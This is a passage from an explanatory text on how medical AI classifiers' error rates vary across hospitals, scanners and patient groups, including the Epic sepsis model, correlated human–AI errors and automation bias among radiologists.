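All three systems that Schurz and colleagues tested did better on Philips images than on GE ones, so Philips images are not always harder for AI. With thresholds set on Philips images, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers in GE images. With thresholds set on GE images, the false alarm rate on Philips images rose by 63% to 442%. Performance also differed between two Swedish regions that both used GE machines, so matching the manufacturer is not enough to predict a system's error rate at a new site.

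Pathology provides further evidence that scanners account for only part of the difference between hospitals. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, a classifier for a lung cancer biomarker had areas under the curve of 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884 on three scanners at one hospital. At two other hospitals the areas were 0.772 and 0.808, though on fewer than 100 slides each. *Finding Holes* tested a classifier for prostate cancer. Its sensitivity was 92% on internal data and 90% on external data, but its specificity fell from 93% to 70%, so the false alarm rate more than quadrupled.

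Small samples can exaggerate such differences. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* reports sensitivities for one type of finding that ranged from 43% to 86% across four centres, but one centre had only 14 positive cases. According to the study, this spread is not proof that the centres truly differ.

A hospital that is about to introduce a classifier needs to know the range of results it might see, which reviews sometimes report as a prediction interval. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* reports an average sensitivity of 90% across nine studies that tested classifiers for the autoimmune disease lupus on independent data. The 95% confidence interval was 77% to 96%, but this describes the uncertainty in the average, not the range a hospital might see. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates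 where the result of a single new study would fall, was 32% to 99%. Some of this width comes from differences between the classifiers, so it overstates the uncertainty about any one product.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known gap between claimed and measured performance is that of a sepsis model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, a supplier of patient record software. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs and requires rapid treatment. The model calculates a patient's risk of it every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but researchers in Michigan measured 0.63 on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients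 had sepsis. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

Epic and the Michigan team used different reference standards. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, when an alert would come too late to help. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition of sepsis was not the one that matters to patients.

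Later studies agreed with the lower figure. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with more than 900,000 patients and found an average area under the curve of 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, meaning that chance explained almost none of the variation between the results.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version outperformed the old one in all four systems. But as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

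Error rates still differed between hospitals despite the better area under the curve. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The reference standard is also still weak, because it counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, which left out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. The model was already in use, so its alerts may have prompted some of those orders, which would make it look more accurate. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived.

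Results can also depend on what counts as one prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three Boston-area hospitals without adjusting it to their patients. They first gave each hospital stay a single score, which was the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. The area under the curve was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every correct one. They then tested, for each hour, whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears. The area fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.86 for sepsis in the next four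 hours.

### Groups hidden inside an average

At the threshold that Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model in Tuttle and colleagues' study detected 62% of sepsis cases, but only 35% of those in patients under 34. This group had just 54 of the 1,049 cases, so it hardly affected the average. With so few cases, the 35% figure is uncertain, but its exact 95% confidence interval, roughly 23% to 49%, is still well below 62%.

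The area under the curve would not have revealed the problem, because it was higher for patients under 34 (0.87) than for those over 69 (0.75). The model was better at ranking younger patients by risk, but it gave them lower scores, so few of them reached the threshold. A lower threshold for younger patients could catch more of their sepsis but would also cause more false alarms.

Researchers can measure a classifier's error rate for a particular group only if their data identify who belongs to it. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems*, a British study, could not compare ethnic groups because fewer than 30% of the women had a recorded ethnicity. It also left out women with breast implants, whose images the algorithms could not process.

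Exclusions like this can hide errors altogether. Epic advises against relying on its second model during a patient's first hour in hospital unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model's sensitivity there was 60% among the remaining patients, but 42% if the excluded patients are counted as missed.

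### Instability that testing may not find

To rule out the instability described earlier, a hospital might slightly alter every test image and check that the network's answers stay the same. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that this check can fail, because for certain tasks a network can be accurate and stable on all its training and test data and still be unstable on a future case.

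In one construction, each input is a point in n-dimensional space, given by n numbers. Half the cases belong to class A and lie at the corners of a cube, and the rest belong to class B and lie some distance outside it. A network that answers "A" for every point in or on the cube and "B" for every point outside makes no errors on these cases, but every class A case lies exactly on its decision boundary. A tiny step from a corner stays inside the cube only if it points inwards along all n axes, which has a probability of 1/2ⁿ for a random step. When n is large, almost any small change to a class A case therefore reverses the answer.

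A second network of the same architecture places the boundary slightly further out, and its answers are stable. (In the 2021 theorem, stability required a larger network.) Neither network makes any errors, so both have the same loss, and the differences between their parameters can be arbitrarily small.

The second network can be unstable too if the data are slightly different. Suppose that k of the 2ⁿ corner cases lie a little further out, exactly on its boundary. The probability that a sample of M cases contains none of them is

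(1 − k/2ⁿ⁺¹)ᴹ

If the sample contains no unstable cases, the network will appear accurate and stable in every check on that sample. With n = 20 and k = 1, a sample needs about 6 million cases to have a 95% chance of including the unstable one. With n = 40, it needs about 6.6 trillion. Even the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 contain 3,072 numbers each.

These figures follow from the rule of three, applied to an event whose probability halves each time n increases by one. The danger in ordinary use is also limited, because a hospital would encounter an unstable case as rarely as its testers did. If one future case in 1,000 were unstable, 3,000 test cases would probably include one, however large n was. Excluding instability completely requires an amount of data that grows exponentially with n, but showing that it is uncommon among ordinary patients does not. This is less reassuring where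 someone might deliberately look for inputs that fool the network.

The theorem assumes that the two classes are at least a fixed distance apart and that the network's first layer has at least 2n units. The units must be of the common type whose output is constant below some value and rises above it, and the last step must be a hard cut-off between the classes. Bastounis and colleagues chose the data distributions for the proof and do not show that medical images resemble them. They prove that an unstable network with the lowest possible loss exists, but not that training would produce it. Penalties on large parameters would not prevent the problem. Training on slightly altered copies of each example might, but checking every possible alteration is impractical when n is large.

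The theorem does not affect the error rate on unaltered cases. Both networks classify every such case correctly, so a confidence interval for that rate remains valid for cases from the same population.

### What a usable error rate contains

In a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), five radiology societies advise hospitals to measure a model's accuracy on their own target population before introducing it. Sensitivity is difficult to measure because it takes a long time to collect enough cancers. The Swiss programme needed two years and six sites to collect 130. But a hospital can discover some problems without waiting for diagnoses. At the Swiss threshold of 23, the AI system flagged 23.5% of Siemens images and 5.0% of Philips images. In 500 images from each machine, that would be about 118 flags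 against 25, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

For the decision itself, the hospital needs an error rate that comes with enough detail to judge whether it applies. The Swiss result for Philips machines can serve as an example:

- Population: women aged 50 to 69 who attended routine screening in the canton of St. Gallen in 2022 and 2023, excluding those whose images the software could not process.
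- Equipment: the Philips MicroDose L50, with version 3.1 of the ProFound AI software.
- Threshold: a score of 23 or higher, with one score per mammogram.
- Reference standard: cancers that radiologists found at screening or that came to light within one year.
- Result and interval: 23 of 35 cancers flagged, a sensitivity of 65.7% (47.8% to 80.9%), and a specificity of 95.4% (94.8% to 95.9%).
- Subgroups: sensitivity and specificity by age and breast density, with the number of cancers in each group.

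The last item is the hardest to supply. Thirty-five cancers divided among four categories of breast density would leave about nine in each. Even if the software found all nine in one category, its miss rate there could be as high as 28%.

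## What a person and a classifier can achieve together

Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of cancers and a classifier misses 10%. If both examine every image, the share of cancers that neither finds depends on these two rates and on whether the radiologist and the classifier tend to miss the same cancers.

If their misses are independent, the classifier misses 10% of the cancers that the radiologist overlooks, just as it misses 10% of the others. Both then miss 2% of cancers (0.2 × 0.1). Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, a paper on self-driving cars, extend this to correlated errors:

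P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. Each square root is the standard deviation of a variable that equals 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection. In the example these are 0.4 and 0.3, so a correlation of 0.5 raises the share of cancers that both miss by 6 percentage points, from 2% to 8%. Of every 20 cancers that the radiologist misses, the classifier then finds 12 instead of 18. The correlation cannot exceed 0.67 in this example, because at that value the radiologist misses every cancer that the classifier misses.

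Errors can be correlated even if neither party influences the other, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that 80% of cancers are easy to see and 20% are hard. The radiologist misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, and the classifier misses 2.5% and 40%. Their overall miss rates are still 20% and 10%, and within each group their misses are independent. Yet both miss the same 6.5% of all cancers, so their misses have a correlation of 0.38.

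*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment that showed this problem in software. Researchers ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program, and the versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

To find out how far errors overlap, a hospital has to have its clinicians and the classifier judge the same cases separately, then compare both with the reference standard. Amoei and colleagues propose such an audit for large language models, but it would work for any classifier. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%, which gives total error rates of 9.5% for the clinician and 7.5% for the model. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases.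 The 1.5% in the example is about twice that, although the correlation between their errors is only about 0.1.

Such an audit needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

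### Acting on one flag or on two

A hospital also needs a rule for when the radiologist and the classifier disagree. It can act if either flags a case, or only if both do. The table shows the results of each rule in the earlier screening example, in which 50 of 10,000 people are ill. The classifier's false alarm rate is 4%, and we assume the radiologist's is 2%.

| Rule | Misses (independent errors) | False alarms (independent errors) | Misses (correlation 0.5) | False alarms (correlation 0.5) |
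|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 10 | 199 | 10 | 199 |
| Classifier alone | 5 | 398 | 5 | 398 |
| Act if either flags | 1 | 589 | 4 | 453 |
| Act only if both flag | 14 | 8 | 11 | 144 |

Acting when either the person or the classifier flags a case reduces misses but produces every false alarm that either would raise alone. Requiring both flags removes most false alarms, but a cancer is missed if either one misses it. Correlation between their errors weakens the benefit of each rule. If the errors are independent, 36 of the 44 cases that both flag are real cancers, but with a correlation of 0.5, only 39 of 183 are.

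If the person's and the classifier's errors are independent, acting on a flag from either one finds four more cancers than the classifier alone and causes 191 more false alarms, or about 48 for each additional cancer. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it finds one more cancer and causes 55 more false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm, as with the choice of threshold. Lowering the classifier's threshold would also find more cancers, so a hospital should check which method causes fewer false alarms for the same number of additional cancers found.

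Experts may have to review many of a classifier's flags to find a useful one. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) describes an AI system that gave a second reading to 25,104 chest X-rays at two Dutch institutions. It flagged 5,289 of them for possible missed findings or discrepancies. Expert radiologists reviewed the flags and confirmed 47 as clinically relevant, or about one in 113.

A compromise is to send disagreements to another clinician, as many screening programmes do when two radiologists disagree. In the example, this would add about 590 readings if errors are independent and 315 if the correlation is 0.5. But this clinician never sees the cancers that both the first clinician and the classifier missed, so these remain undetected.

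### A second classifier as a check

A hospital short of radiologists might use a second classifier to check the first. If each fails once in 1,000 cases, a correlation of 0.01 between their errors raises the rate of joint failure from one in a million, the rate for independent errors, to about one in 91,000. Proving that the correlation is low enough to ignore would take millions of cases, as Gottschalk and colleagues show, so adding a second classifier does not spare the hospital from testing for very rare errors.

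They also measured the correlation between the errors of pairs of small convolutional networks that classified handwritten letters or the photographs in CIFAR-10. When both networks learned from the same examples, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.74, and giving them different architectures made almost no difference. Training them on separate examples lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66 but also made the networks less accurate. For the letters, these two effects cancelled out. The formula implies that both networks misread about 6.5% of letters whether or not they shared training examples, compared with about 1% if their errors had been independent.

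Gottschalk and colleagues could remove the correlation by penalising shared errors during training, but this made the individual networks worse. Showing the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit worked better, though it still did not make their errors independent. These were small networks and simple images, so the exact correlations may not apply to a commercial product. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) shows that near-independence is possible. Its classifiers learned from different examples and used different features of each case. The covariance of their errors was around 0.01, compared with 0.24 for identical classifiers that are right 60% of the time. As with the blood tests described earlier, a second opinion helps most when it draws on different information.

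Buying a second model from a different company may not be enough to avoid shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

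This is a problem when one model grades another's work, because the grader marks their shared errors as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated models less accurate than themselves.

The correlation in the formula concerns how often both are wrong, not how often they agree on a wrong answer. The distinction matters a great deal in a two-class task, because two classifiers that are both wrong must give the same answer. Some of the agreement may also come from faulty tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all or nearly all of 37 models got wrong, and traced some of their agreement to flaws in the questions.

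*ClinEdge* (2026) measured joint failure more directly, on difficult cases from real patients. Experts judged seven AI systems, and pairs of systems received the same verdict on an average of 74.4% of cases, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed a second fracture.

A person may be a better check on a machine than another machine is, because people's errors seem to differ more from the machine's. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that image classifiers made judgments more like each other's than like people's, even when researchers varied the classifiers' training labels and underlying networks. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020) found mostly weak correlations between the errors of people and networks on altered pictures, although mild distortion caused too few errors for reliable estimates.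 *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with language models on 2,133 written medical cases. According to Amoei and colleagues, the errors of a physician and a model differed more than those of two models.

People and machines find some of the same cases difficult. Amoei and colleagues cite a mammography study in which lesions that were difficult for radiologists were also difficult for AI.

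### Correlation neglect and trust

The rules above combine two separate yes-or-no judgments. When a classifier advises a person instead, the person sees its output and decides how much weight to give it. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model how this weighting can go wrong.

The model expresses evidence as a log-likelihood ratio:

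ℓ = log [P(evidence | ill) / P(evidence | healthy)]

The log-likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is positive if the evidence favours illness and negative if it favours health, and the values for independent pieces of evidence add up. If illness and health are equally likely at first, evidence that is four times as likely in an ill person as in a healthy one raises the probability of illness to 80%. A second, equally strong and independent piece raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the classifier's output is based on the same shadow that the radiologist has already seen, the probability should stay at 80%. Treating shared evidence as if it were independent is called correlation neglect.

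In the model, person and machine each observe some of the available clues. Each party's capability, τ, is the number of clues it observes times the informativeness of one clue, and its accuracy alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. The overlap coefficient λ is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. Two further numbers describe the person's behaviour:

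- Awareness, α, runs from 0 to 1. Someone with α = 1 judges the overlap correctly, and someone with α = 0 ignores it.
- Trust, β, multiplies the weight that the person gives to the machine's evidence. A value of 1 means no discount, and a lower value means undertrust.

A person with full awareness and a trust of 1 is never less accurate than either party alone. A person who ignores overlap decides by the sign of ℓ_person + β × ℓ_machine, and the accuracy of the team becomes

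Φ[(τ_P + βτ_M) / √(2(τ_P + β²τ_M + 2βλτ_M))]

where P stands for the person and M for the machine. The term with λ is the penalty for counting shared clues twice. Depending on the overlap and the machine's capability, the most accurate option is now the person alone, the team, or the machine alone. Kong and colleagues call these regions impairment, complementarity and automation.

The table follows a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone, has a trust of 1 and ignores an overlap of 90%.

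| Machine alone | Person with machine | Most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 58.8% | 75.4% | person alone |
| 64.7% | 75.1% | person alone |
| 76.0% | 76.6% | team |
| 77.1% | 76.9% | machine alone |

Between the first two rows, the machine improves by six percentage points but the team gets slightly worse. The better machine observes more clues, but the person already has nine in ten of them. Counting these shared clues twice gives their random variation too much influence over the decision, and the few new clues do not make up for it. A good enough machine adds enough new information to outweigh the double counting. An even more capable machine does better alone, because the person's handling of the evidence holds the team back.

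At a trust of 1, the team is the best option when the machine's capability is between 2λ − 1 and (1 + √(1 + 8λ))/(4λ) times the person's, where λ is the overlap. For an overlap of 90%, the range is narrow, from 0.80 to 1.07. For an overlap of 50%, it runs from 0 to 1.62, so adding even a weak machine does not make the team worse than the person alone.

Undertrust can protect a person who ignores overlap. The machine can make such a person less accurate only if the overlap λ exceeds 1 − β/2, where β is the person's trust, so halving trust from 1 to 0.5 raises that threshold from 50% to 75%. But undertrust wastes a strong machine's evidence, so the machine alone overtakes the team sooner. The best level of trust therefore depends on the machine and the overlap.

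The formula predicts little harm unless people trust the machine too much. At a trust of 1, it predicts that the team will do at most about 1.4 percentage points worse than the person alone. Larger losses in a real clinic would need another explanation, such as automation bias.

Kong and colleagues estimated trust and overlap from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a language model's response and gave a final answer. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers. The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with the model's help.

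| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Worker with model | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Estimated overlap | 7% | 13% |

GPT-4o did better alone than with a worker. For Llama, a weaker model, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Workers' estimated trust in the models was 0.285, so they gave the models' evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. In a simulation, a rule with better-calibrated trust raised accuracy to 87.7% for workers with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points for workers with Llama. The rule used only the worker's confidence and the model's usual accuracy on the question, whereas the workers could also read the model's reasoning.

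These data do not test the model's prediction that assistance can harm a worker, because at a trust of 0.285 harm would require an overlap above 86%, far higher than either estimate. The data rule out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely, but are too imprecise to show how aware of it they were. Most importantly, the workers were answering multiple-choice questions, and Kong and colleagues warn that their estimates need not carry over to medicine. A radiologist and a classifier examining the same image may share much more of their evidence than these workers shared with a language model.

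*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same six researchers, makes a more general point that does not depend on these estimates. The benefit of assistance equals the value of the information that the machine adds to what the person knows, minus a penalty for using it badly. The added value can be much smaller than the value of the machine alone if the person already has most of its evidence, but it can also be larger. Suppose that a disease affects 0.5% of patients and that doctors treat anyone whose probability of having it is above 10%. If the doctor's evidence is 10 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, the probability is still only 4.8%. Equally strong evidence from the classifier alone gives the same probability. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they raise the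 probability to 33%, above the treatment threshold that neither reaches alone.

Amin and colleagues also argue that a more capable machine does not necessarily overlap less with the person in the clues it uses. If the machine learns to use more clues, drawn at random from a fixed pool, the expected share of its clues that the person already has stays the same. Reducing that share requires choosing clues that people tend to miss.

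### The no-free-lunch theorem

To avoid the correlation neglect that people show, a formula needs more than well-calibrated probabilities. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn the probabilities of two or more calibrated parties into a yes-or-no decision. They prove that if such a rule is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the task, it must always follow the same party, except that it may follow another party who gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

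An example with 150 patients shows why:

| Reader's probability | Classifier's probability | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

Suppose a reader and a classifier assess the same 150 patients, and both are perfectly calibrated. Each gives 100 patients a 90% probability of being ill, and 90 of those patients are ill. Each gives the other 50 a probability of 40%, and 20 of those are ill. If a probability above 50% counts as a diagnosis of illness, each alone is wrong about 30 patients. The two disagree about 20 patients, all of whom are healthy. Averaging the two probabilities, or following whichever is more confident, classifies all 20 as ill and is wrong about 40 patients in total. A probability of 90% is reliable on average but not among the patients about whom the two disagree.

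Someone who had seen this table would treat the disputed patients as healthy and be wrong about only 20. According to Peng and colleagues, collaboration can have guarantees if the parties' predictions are independent or if the rule for combining them uses data on how the predictions jointly relate to the outcome. A hospital can seldom assume independence, but an audit like the one Amoei and colleagues propose would supply the joint data.

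The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that averaging usually fails. It also treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. But knowing whose answer to follow is also difficult in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 language models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, and the best single model on 90.5%.

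### What experiments have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

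The outcome depended strongly on which party was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
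| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on the AI. The results varied widely between experiments. The baseline was the better of two measured scores, which favours whichever party happened to do well, so chance may account for part of the average loss.

Losses were concentrated in tasks that required choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27), which include most uses of a classifier. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference.

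A trial with 50 physicians gave a similar result. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Again, people did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35) in the 171 results that allowed this comparison. Excluding outliers reduced this loss to −0.20. Unlike in the 2024 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the researchers treat such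 patterns as ideas for further experiments. They checked only small samples of the agents' work. They also excluded experiments with simple classifiers, so the 2024 figures remain more relevant to a system that reads mammograms.

Both analyses found weak evidence that dividing the work helps. In the later one, combinations in which people and AI handled different parts of a task did better, though other features of those experiments may explain the difference. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments in which researchers assigned the parts in advance, too few for a firm result. In more than 95% of the systems it covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Its average loss therefore applies to machines that advise a person, and is little guide to how machines that read independently or sort cases would perform.

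## How people respond to a classifier's errors

A classifier's mistakes can lead the person it advises to make two kinds of error, and automation bias can cause both. An error of commission is acting on a false alarm, for example by sending a healthy woman for a biopsy. An error of omission is overlooking something because the classifier raised no alarm.

The habits behind these errors are called compliance, which means acting on alarms, and reliance, which means taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that nothing is wrong. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, and misses give them a reason to rely less. But people see far more false alarms than misses. The earlier screening example has about 80 false alarms for every miss. Further tests usually expose a false alarm within weeks, whereas a missed cancer may not be found for a year or more. A radiologist could therefore become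 too sceptical of the classifier's flags while relying too much on it when it flags nothing.

### Following a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged the radiologists to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

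| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion correct | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists miscategorized more than half of the mammograms when the suggested category was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

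The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging also reports. The gap between the two columns therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated half the mammograms correctly on their own, each effect would account for about 30 percentage points of their gap.

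Experiments that measure unaided accuracy can show how much people gain from a classifier's correct answers and lose from its errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points for students). Participants answered before they saw the AI's answer, which may have limited its influence.

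Anchoring, the tendency for people's judgments to stay close to the first information they receive, can make a wrong suggestion harder to reject. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) told radiologists to look at the software's marks before the original scan, an order that favours anchoring. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial detection program and once without. The program raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans.

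The three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings of the falsely marked places when they read alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the program. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the program, compared with 9 without it. For the three moderately experienced readers, the number of certain ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and for the three most experienced it stayed at 19. When the program made readers more suspicious, they had usually been certain without it that the artery was normal, so the false marks changed firm opinions as well as tentative ones.

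The same inexperienced readers also gained the most from the program. They found 69% of aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but this change could be due to chance. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and reading time fell by about a quarter. Each group had only three readers, so the differences between levels of experience are uncertain.

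People can make errors of commission even when they don't trust the classifier. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked place for legal reasons, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. People also follow wrong advice from other people. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a risk of taking advice from any source.

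### Experts and lay users

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how expertise affects people's response to a classifier. It is a preprint of a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph with and without a classifier that was right about ten of the 12. Some saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction, similar images, or an explanation written by a language model.

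Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the classifier to 75.8% with it. The changes below are in percentage points.

| What people saw | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

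The written explanations helped most when the classifier was right and did most harm when it was wrong. In all four groups, the loss from a wrong prediction was about 1.6 times the gain from a correct one. The explanations therefore seem to have made people follow the classifier more often without helping them to recognise its mistakes. Lay users still benefited overall because the classifier was usually right. If their responses stayed the same, written explanations would lower their accuracy once the classifier was right less than 61% of the time:

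21.1 / (21.1 + 13.4) = 0.61

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the classifier, and its suggestions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues report that the physicians benefited whether or not the classifier was right. In Zewe's MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas lay people may use its explanation to form an opinion.

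The physicians' resistance to wrong suggestions may be partly due to the difficulty of their task. Their unaided accuracy was 11.5%, so a wrong suggestion could lower it by at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay users' accuracy could fall by about 70 points. Even so, both groups did worse with wrong suggestions if they saw them before making their own judgment. Experience also seems to matter among doctors in training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents chose the right management for 84.0% of breast cases with a correct risk estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one, and residents early in their training were the most affected.

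### Trusting silence

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied errors of omission with ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined them again six weeks later with a commercial system that marked suspicious regions. For 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This happened even though the readers had a median of 14 years' experience, but Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, notes that they had little experience with AI.

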